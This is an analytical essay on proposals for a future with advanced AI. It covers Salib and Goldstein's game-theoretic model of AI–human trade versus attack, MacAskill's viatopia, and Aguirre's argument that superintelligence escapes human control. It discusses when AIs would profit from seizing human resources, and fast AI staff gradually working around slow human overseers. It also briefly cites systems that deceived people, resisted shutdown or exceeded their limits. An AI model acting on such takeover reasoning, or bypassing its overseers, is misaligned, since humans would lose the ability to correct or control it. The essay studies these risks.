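Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against an attacker. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace.

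A ban on deleting AIs would not reliably prevent conflict. In the paper's example, humans still make the AIs work for them but treat them better, which leaves humans with 3,500 and AIs with 1,500. The AIs would then rather obey than fight, and humans would rather exploit the AIs than leave them alone. This works only if the AIs get more than 1,000 and humans keep more than 3,000, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack yields only 3,999, no division works. Humans could also withdraw the protection once they felt safe, and the AIs would know this.

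Contracts help because they create new wealth. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time, but they can't enforce a promise by the two sides not to destroy each other, because a successful attack would leave no court. In the game, each small bargain is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from an attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would then keep the peace out of self-interest.

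AIs would need property rights to keep what they earned, and the right to sue anyone who harmed them. However, Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs freely improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their abilities secret, because each could upset the balance. Somebody would have to enforce those limits, so the peace would not be entirely self-enforcing.

### What people could still sell

The game assumes that every bargain stays worth 3. Salib and Goldstein accept that if people have nothing to offer, the AIs' best strategy is again to seize what people own. Selling land and other resources would keep the peace only until people had none left to sell, so human work has to stay valuable.

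Trade between people and AIs might last because of what economists call comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in fees. She pays an accountant $300 instead, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers, because any chip it used to steer a repair robot would be unavailable for finding primes. This reasoning applies however clever the AI becomes. Salib and Goldstein therefore say that such trade could in theory last "a very long time indeed".

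Whether markets can preserve a human share depends on what the AI is short of. Suppose a worker needs 10 kilowatts of power to live, while a repair robot needs 1 kilowatt and a chip. Hiring the worker frees a chip, which is valuable if chips are scarce and power is plentiful. But if power is scarce and chips are plentiful, the worker costs about ten times as much as the robot. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would want to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. An AI economy might be short of chips in one century and energy in the next, so the human share would have to survive every energy shortage. Even when hiring people is profitable, the wage may not cover their living costs, as Bostrom's comparison with horses showed.

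Falling prices could help people keep a share of the economy. As farming and manufacturing became more efficient in the twentieth century, they shrank as a share of the economy. If AI makes most goods cheap, spending on them might shrink in the same way, and services that only people can provide would take up more of the total. This requires that there still be jobs that AIs can't do or that customers want a person to do.

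Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they concern only humans, none of whom was thousands of times as capable as the others. The article also gives a less encouraging example, the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. This enriched the inquisitors but hurt Portugal as a whole by driving away much of its trade.

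Treating "AIs" as a single player seems to overlook that one AI might gain by robbing people even if AIs as a group would lose. The others would then need a way to stop it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the first AI at this level may act as a single agent, with many copies that share its goals. That would remove the problem, but it would also remove Hanson's reason for AIs to care about law.

### Where cooperation fails

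The figure of 1,667 bargains leaves out discounting, which counts a bargain for less if it lies far in the future or might never happen. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general just mean that cooperation needs more bargains to come out ahead, but this is true only if the discount is small enough. If each bargain is worth *g*, and each counts for a fraction *d* less than the one before, all future bargains together are worth *g*/*d*. With *g* at 3, this exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. Above that, no number of bargains is enough. The limit is about 20% a year for two sides that trade daily, but only 0.06% a year for two sides that strike one large bargain a year.

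Changing one or two numbers at a time shows how the peace could break down:

| Situation | Gain per bargain | Discount per bargain | Total from trade | Gain from attack | Better for an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 5,000 | Trade |
| Trade may soon end | 3 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,000 | Attack |
| Human work loses most of its value | 0.3 | 0.01% | 3,000 | 5,000 | Attack |
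| AIs find better uses for human property | 3 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 40,000 | Attack |
| Human work loses value, but an attack would ruin most of the prize | 0.3 | 0.01% | 3,000 | 1,000 | Trade |

The last row resembles a suggestion in one of the article's footnotes that people could build a system that automatically destroys resources the AIs want if the AIs take over. It would keep the peace after human work had lost most of its value, but it is uncomfortably close to Kahn's doomsday device.

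The table covers only the case where the AI trusts people not to attack. In the starting case, the AI should keep trading unless it puts the chance of a human attack above 96%. If trade were worth only 5,100, a 9% chance would be enough to make attacking better. Mutual attack therefore remains possible even when both sides would do better by trading. Salib and Goldstein argue that law can help by giving both sides the same expectation about what the other will do.

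Peace also depends on both sides expecting trade to continue, with no known end date. If they knew which bargain would be the last, each would want to attack before it, and then even earlier, to act before the other did. People who expected AIs to overpower them within the next 1,666 bargains would have a similar reason to attack now.

A more serious problem is that the game ends after an attack, so the winner's 5,000 never grows, while trade keeps producing wealth. In reality, a victorious AI could put what it had seized to work. If this earned it another 2 in each period in which it would otherwise have made a bargain, attacking would be worth 25,000 at a discount of 0.01%, still less than the 30,000 from trade. But if it earned 3 per period, attacking would be better however patient the AI was. In the long run, the better choice therefore depends on whether an AI gains more each year from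 dealing with people than it could earn from their land, energy and machines. Comparative advantage can keep the gain from trade above zero, but that gain might still be smaller than what the AI could make from human property.

Fear of losing a war could still deter an AI that would profit from winning one. Salib and Goldstein limit their main argument to moderately powerful AIs, which could plausibly lose. They accept that much stronger AIs may neither need people nor have reason to fear them, although they think comparative advantage could make some superintelligent AIs an exception. Their model therefore supports peace between roughly matched sides better than it supports peace with a superintelligence.

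### Marx's failed forecast

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, including one with AIs and space colonies. They compare people who predict human disempowerment with Karl Marx, who noticed that industrial capitalism pushed wages down and concentrated wealth, and expected it to end in crisis. Instead, wages rose, and democracies built welfare states and broke up monopolies such as Standard Oil. They think Marx identified real dangers but failed to see how markets and voters would respond.

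Marx's failed prediction is a fair warning against extending one trend and ignoring how people react to it. But workers in industrial countries could go on strike, and governments needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions responded to workers because of this need, and they expect AI to remove it. Their theory therefore also explains why Marx was wrong, so we can't use his error to decide which side is right about AI.

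Goldstein and Salib expect markets to remain useful because prices draw out knowledge that people can't easily put into words, and because competition rewards new ideas. AI may also make it easier to strike bargains and detect fraud. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that two parties who only want as many resources as possible will have nothing to trade. Goldstein and Salib reply that such parties can still gain by specializing. For example, one could develop better spacecraft while the other finds better ways to turn matter into computers.

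An efficient market can still leave people with almost nothing. Economists call an outcome efficient if no change could benefit someone without harming someone else, and an economy in which AIs own nearly everything can meet that standard. Markets also tend to move resources to whoever can use them most productively, which for land and energy may be the AIs. Goldstein and Salib rely on taxes and transfers to correct the distribution of wealth, so the human share depends on democracy.

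One of their arguments for democracy is that leaders who need many supporters to stay in power have reason to spend on things that benefit everyone. A ruler with $100 billion to spend who depends on 1,000 supporters can give each of them $100 million. With the same budget, an elected leader who depends on 50 million voters could give each only $2,000, and will usually do better by paying for roads, schools and research. The argument applies to any future leader who needs that many votes.

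Another argument is that the rich accept democracy because they fear the poor will revolt. The rich can promise to pay more tax, but they may break the promise once the danger has passed. The right to vote is harder to take back, so granting it makes the promise believable. AI police might remove this motive by making revolt hopeless. Goldstein and Salib respond that new technology could also give ordinary citizens more powerful weapons, and that AIs working for the state might have goals of their own and bargain with its leaders. Neither possibility is very reassuring, because widespread access to such weapons would itself be extremely dangerous, and the AIs might bargain only for themselves.

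Democracy also lets people correct mistakes. Voters don't need to know the best policy, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove the government. Holding an election every four years would mean 2,500 elections in 10,000 years. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of producing a mistake that voters could never undo, democracy would have a 78% chance of avoiding all such mistakes. If the risk per election were one in 1,000, that chance would fall to 8%. Mistakes that voters can undo don't affect this calculation, however common they are. Much of the disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is about how often a mistake would take away the voters' power to reverse it.

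Most of this shows that markets and democracy would work well if people kept them, not that they would last. The same applies to Goldstein and Salib's reply to Finnveden and colleagues, which is that no institution in history has had the uncontested power that the argument for permanent institutions assumes, and that elections and the separation of powers exist to prevent such power. That is a good reason to think such an institution is less likely to arise in a democracy, provided that the democracy survives the arrival of AI.

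### Who would depend on whom

Goldstein and Salib also reply directly to *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people who lost their wages would vote for redistribution, and that the payments would let them remain the economy's main customers. Businesses would still make what people want, even if AIs did nearly all the work. If the government collected 30% of all income and paid it to people with no other earnings, their share would stay at 30% even if the economy became a thousand times as large, but only as long as the tax remained in place.

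They think the comparison with rentier states is mistaken. In Beblawi's original account, a rentier state gets its income from abroad and needs only a few people to collect it. The standard example is a Gulf monarchy that owns its oil. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. They add that Norway has a great deal of oil money, but its government remains responsive to its citizens because it depends on both voters and private companies.

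This correction is useful, but the government's dependence on AI owners protects only those owners. The government depends on most citizens if most of them own some of the AI, but on a few companies if they own nearly all of it. If the government itself owns the AI, the country looks much more like a Gulf monarchy. Goldstein and Salib also consider AIs that own themselves and sell their labour, which would make the government depend mainly on the AIs.

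They argue that concentrated ownership may matter less than it seems, because a majority of voters can always tax or even seize a company's wealth. They call this a "stable equilibrium within democracy", and it is stable as long as the courts and police carry out what the voters decide. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this, since AI might do the policing and the company might fund campaigns that shape how people vote. The reply is therefore more convincing about where governments would get their money than about who would control the police and the army.

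### Votes that anyone can copy

AIs with their own goals might eventually want to vote. Goldstein and Salib think new laws could let markets absorb AI participants, but they see a serious problem for elections, because copying an AI is much cheaper than raising a child. If an AI and its copies doubled in number every month, they would outnumber 100 million human voters in 27 months. People could also create AIs that shared their political views, so whoever bought the most computing power could decide the election.

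The paper's suggested remedies include denying the vote to AIs that only carry out someone else's wishes, limiting how fast AIs may reproduce, and capping their combined votes at a fixed share of the total. The United States already limits majorities in similar ways, through the Senate and the Bill of Rights. A cap would directly preserve the human share of political power. But AIs that owned most of the economy would have a strong reason to remove the cap, and a single successful attempt would end that protection.

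## 2025 to 2026: arrangements expected or intended to be temporary

Goldstein and Salib want markets and democracy to last forever, whereas MacAskill hopes for a society that can find its way to a very good future, even if that society then gives way to something else. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and whom Tegmark credited with the idea of the gatekeeper, expects people to lose control of any superintelligence they build. He would have them keep to weaker AI until they know how to go further safely. Arrangements like these don't need to last long to succeed. The danger is that they end before they have done their job, or that an interim society never moves on.

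### A society to pass through

MacAskill calls his interim society "viatopia", meaning "by way of this place". Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as an intermediate stage at which society is on track to reach a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to the high ground that people lost in the wilderness should head for, because they will see more from there even if they don't yet know where to go.

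MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias often look dreadful to later generations. "Protopians", a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives them no way to choose when many huge problems arrive together. When an 80,000 Hours interviewer asked whether viatopia was trivially obvious, MacAskill replied that it leads to different decisions. Someone who wants to cure diseases quickly may favour building AI as fast as possible, while someone aiming for viatopia might accept slower cures to reduce the risk of locking in a bad future.

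A note in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter edition of the essay, formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". That outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If it is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a society with a 55% chance of the first and a 45% chance of the second would qualify, although few people would describe it as on track. For readers who reject expected-value calculations, the note gives a stricter test that requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

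MacAskill also gives a provisional list of conditions for a viatopia. It should have things that are useful whatever its people want, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. It should keep many futures open and help people reflect on their values, so that better arguments win over time. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these structures.

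The last condition seems to conflict with keeping futures open. In the interview, MacAskill gives the convention that wrote the American constitution as an example of how to combine the two. About 40 people debated for three months and agreed on a set of procedures. This fixed how decisions would be made but left room for change, which is very different from giving one family absolute power. The distinction is useful, but an open method can still protect a grave wrong, as when slavery survived under that constitution for more than seventy years.

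The "long reflection", which MacAskill and Ord proposed earlier, is one version of viatopia. It is a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what the best society would be. Goldstein and Salib quote MacAskill's view from 2022 that many centuries of this would be worthwhile before any irreversible step. By 2026 he thought that superintelligence might make the reflection quite short in calendar time, and that it was unwise to assume a viatopia must last long. A shorter period is much easier to keep stable. With a 0.1% yearly risk of collapse, a society has a 67% chance of lasting 400 years but a 99.5% chance of lasting five.

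### How it would finish

A successful viatopia would lead to a near-best future, which MacAskill describes in the interview as at least 90% as good as the best we could have. He considers three ways to get there. If removing obvious evils such as poverty and dictatorship were enough, we would probably get there anyway, and viatopia would hardly matter. If the target is narrower, most people with power might come to agree on the right moral view and act on it. He doubts this, partly because people often accept a moral argument without acting on it. He puts more hope in compromise between groups that want different things. Someone who mainly wants to preserve the Earth could leave distant star systems to someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, and both might get 99.99% of what they want.

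Compromise is harder between groups that all want as many resources as possible. Suppose two groups of equal power each consider the other's favourite kind of life worthless. If they divide everything equally, each gets 50% of what it would have achieved alone. They can do better only if some hybrid life is more than 50% as good by both standards, and MacAskill guesses that there usually isn't one. With ten such groups, each would get 10%. If only one of the ten is right about what matters, the result falls far short of a near-best future.

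His biggest worry about this route is extortion. If one group pays another to stop doing something cruel, a third has a reason to threaten cruelty in order to get paid. The bargain would also have to hold for a very long time, because a group that later seized its neighbour's star systems could undo much of the bargain's value. Viatopia can be brief only because whatever comes next has to solve the problem of durability.

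A commenter on the newsletter edition suggested a viatopia "all the way down", in which society never gives a final answer about how to live. This would avoid committing everyone to a mistake, but it would make the intermediate state permanent. It would also require an institution, close to the sort Finnveden and colleagues described, to permanently stop any group from making an irreversible choice.

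### The charge of illiberalism

Goldstein and Salib call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal" because both sound liberal in the abstract but might require illiberal measures in practice.

Goldstein and Salib argue against viatopia by imagining a choice between two strategies. In the first, a small group with good morals seizes power, ends democracy and steers society indefinitely. This has a 20% chance of succeeding, which would produce a society worth 50% of the maximum, just enough to count as a viatopia. The second strategy preserves markets and democracy and is certain to produce a society worth 45%, which doesn't count. The coup has an expected value of only 10%, but it offers the only chance of a formal viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which strategy to choose under MacAskill's approach.

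The example is a good argument against treating the 50% line as a target. However, the definition only separates societies that qualify from those that don't, which doesn't imply that people should maximise their chance of qualifying. The democratic strategy has a much higher expected value, which is the measure MacAskill uses. In his notes, he also counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so someone could hold that no future reached through a dictator's seizure of power is near-best, however kind the dictator is.

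In the interview, MacAskill also argues against concentrating power in a single actor, which some people who worry about existential risk favor as a way to guide humanity through the most dangerous years. He says that any single actor probably has the wrong moral views, that the people who rise to total power are often terrible, and that rulers without equals are less likely to examine their values. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that their own proposal may be one kind of viatopia. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* had suggested something similar about markets, and agreed when questioned that markets would also need redistribution.

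The objection to the long reflection is harder to answer. An economy that grows by 3% a year is more than 360 times as large after 200 years. If people spent those two centuries working out how to handle that growth, it would happen before they finished, unless someone blocked it. Goldstein and Salib ask whether a long reflection would need bans on settling space and developing AI.

A milder version would forbid only irreversible steps. MacAskill's examples were locking in values and spreading to other star systems. An economy could grow a great deal without doing either. The ban would still need an enforcer, because the first group to break it could claim an enormous amount of territory.

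AI could shorten the reflection, but it would also speed up the economy, which reduces the benefit. Two centuries of growth at 3% amount to about eight and a half doublings. If the economy doubled every year, the same growth would take eight and a half years, and the reflection would have to run more than 23 times as fast to finish in that time.

Goldstein and Salib also consider leaving the whole reflection to a superintelligence, which might do millions of years of thinking in an hour. If most people rejected its conclusions, forcing people to obey them would be illiberal, while only arguing for them in public might not persuade anyone. If the long reflection just means the debate that free societies have carried on for centuries, it is harmless, but then it is unclear what its supporters want to change.

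### Ending too early, or never

An intermediate society can end too early if someone overthrows it or takes an irreversible step before people have finished deliberating. It can also stall, even if nobody seizes power. MacAskill notes that future technology could let people screen out unwelcome arguments, or alter their own minds so that they never consider them. Religious believers might do this to protect their faith. If enough people withdrew from the debate, it could never reach a conclusion.

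In a made-up example, a society has a 2% chance each year of completing its reflection, a 0.5% chance of collapsing and a 0.5% chance of freezing. Its chance of completing the reflection before anything else happens is 2 / (2 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 67%. Changing the yearly chances gives:

| Situation | Completes | Collapses | Freezes | Chance of completing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 67% |
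| Reflection goes twice as fast | 4% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 80% |
| Both dangers halve | 2% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 80% |
| A strong guardian prevents most collapses but resists change | 2% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 56% |

The guardian in the last row makes the society last longer on average but less likely to succeed. The planned handover in Goertzel's AI Nanny proposal had a similar problem. Spreading power widely, as MacAskill recommends, would make it harder for any one guardian to refuse to step aside. But the many groups sharing power may never agree that the reflection is complete, and his list of conditions doesn't specify who would decide.

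One way around this is to avoid making a single decision. MacAskill mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue different ideals and people can leave any of them. In MacAskill's own version, the best societies win out over time because people choose them. In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, people had a similar choice, and many ended up with meaningless lives. Free movement favors the societies that attract people, which may not be the best ones.

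### The slow chief executive

The interview mostly sets aside the possibility that AI escapes human control, which is the main concern of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre argues against building AGI, by which he means AI that is at once highly capable, general and autonomous, because he thinks it would lead to superintelligence that people could not control.

In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of that essay, he asks readers to imagine running a company whose staff work 100 times as fast as they do. His later paper *Control Inversion*, which argues that superintelligence would take power from its builders rather than give it to them, uses a factor of 50. Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435* that several weeks of work go by while the chief executive sleeps. At 50 times human speed, an eight-hour night gives the staff 400 hours, or ten forty-hour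 weeks. The staff mean well, but they can't keep waiting for decisions, so they find ways to work around the chief executive and gradually take over running the company.

Unlike the threats Tegmark described for his enslaved god, this doesn't require anyone to escape, attack or become corrupt. Competition makes the problem worse. A military commander whose enemy uses fast AI doesn't have time to question every recommendation, and the recommendations will keep turning out to be good. Aguirre asks at what point the human's job becomes clicking "yes, go ahead".

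Controllers without rivals could insist on a slower pace. Aguirre accepts that AGI need not lead to superintelligence, and that people might prevent it if AGI were fairly centralised and its owners felt no pressure to race. He doubts that anyone can reach that position safely. In his analysis, a race ends when an agreement or outside force stops it, when one side wins and stops the others, when the sides destroy one another's capacity to continue, or when several reach superintelligence at about the same time. Any side that seems close to winning gives the others a reason to attack, perhaps first by sabotaging its training runs. Tegmark expected the owners of several enslaved gods to be similarly tempted to attack one another, but in Aguirre's analysis the fighting could start before anyone has built a superintelligence.

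Aguirre compares humans controlling a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The fern could not steer the company even if the bylaws required everyone to do what it wanted. He cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, which, as he roughly puts it, requires a controller to have as many knobs and dials as the system has degrees of freedom. He says the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but concedes that the formal results are less thorough than those in pure mathematics.

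The law seems less decisive than he suggests, because a controller only has to manage the things it cares about. A taxi passenger can control where she goes without understanding the engine, since she can name a street and see whether she has arrived. A fern can do neither. People could give a superintelligence instructions, but they would also need to know whether it had followed them, and for much of its work they might have to rely on its own account.

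*Control Inversion* distinguishes control from alignment. Meaningful control requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. A superintelligence that obeyed people only because it wanted to would be aligned but not controlled, and human rule would last only as long as the system kept wanting to obey, as with Tegmark's four AI rulers.

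Aguirre also doubts that each generation of AI could safely align the next. In his example, the fern persuades a first grader to look after it, the first grader writes instructions for a second grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every step may appear to work, but what happens to the fern depends on whether the people at the top care about ferns. This argument assumes that nobody along the way can check how well the instructions were passed on.

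*Control Inversion* cites as evidence present-day systems that have deceived people or resisted shutdown. In 2026, developers also reported that AI agents had acted outside the limits set for them. These cases show that current controls sometimes fail, but they reveal very little about far more capable systems, which might be better at evading controls but might also be subject to much better controls.

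The paper's abstract states that whoever first develops superintelligence would not control it "for long if at all". This claim is much firmer than Tegmark's "could" in 2017, although it gives no number of years. It applies to the current path. The paper allows that formally verified systems, developed with extreme care, might in theory offer a way to keep control, but that would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

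One ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, leaves a small committee in control. If Aguirre is right, its members would be in the same position as the slow chief executive. Having no rivals would give them more time but would not help them understand what the AI was doing. MacAskill's objection to concentrated power would also apply, though less strongly than to a single ruler, because committee members can challenge one another.

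### Staying with tools

Aguirre proposes "Tool AI" as an alternative in the chapter *Engineering the future*. Developers could build systems with one or two of his three features but would have to avoid fully combining all three. AlphaGo, for instance, is extremely capable but only plays Go. Developers could also combine several limited systems in ways that people can monitor. Makers of autonomous systems would have to state the probability of a failure and justify it, as engineers already do for other dangerous technology.

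He describes this as a choice not to replace humanity "at least for a while", and says people can wait to build more powerful AI until they can guarantee that it is safe. Waiting would delay some cures, but he quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought AI models no larger than GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of extraordinary economic growth. If so, people might go a generation without feeling that they were giving up much.

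Aguirre says such tools are manageable "probably, in principle", at least while they remain about as powerful as the best systems of March 2025. Some of his own remarks suggest that the limits would be hard to maintain. He says that pushing one of the three features very hard tends to increase the others, and that any useful AI is likely to spread because it is software. Tegmark expected progress to end the egalitarian utopia by producing superintelligence, and a world full of advanced tools would be even closer to producing it.

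The limits on computing power that Aguirre proposes would also need regular revision. Suppose a dangerous system needs 1,000 times as much computing power as the law allows, but better methods halve that requirement every year. After about ten years, developers could build the system without exceeding the limit. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to restrict machines that people already used for harmless work.

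The show notes for Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools, not AI replacements*, an interview about Aguirre's later essays, list liability, access limits and international cooperation among the proposed safeguards. People would have to keep enforcing these, whereas the gatekeeper of 2017 would have enforced its ban without human help. Relying on governments avoids having to trust a superintelligence, but governments can lose interest or decide to build one themselves.

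A world of tools would still need people, an advantage that most of the other scenarios lack. Aguirre argues that stopping short of full replacement would avoid the collapse in wages that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People would also keep much of their leverage over institutions. But each company would still be tempted to be the first to replace its workers.

Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof could help keep AI under human control. Programmers would prove that a system has a certain property, such as that a human can shut it down. He names Tegmark among the researchers who have explored this idea. Proving that an off switch works is a more modest aim than guaranteeing an AI's goals, which Tegmark said in 2017 nobody knew how to do. Such a proof could ease Tegmark's worry that an enslaved god would break out, but not his worry about the people in charge of it.

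When Aguirre wrote, such proofs were possible only for quite short programs and simple properties. If they ever covered powerful AI, they would help people decide when to end the period of tools, by letting them check whether a proposed system met the standard they had been waiting for.
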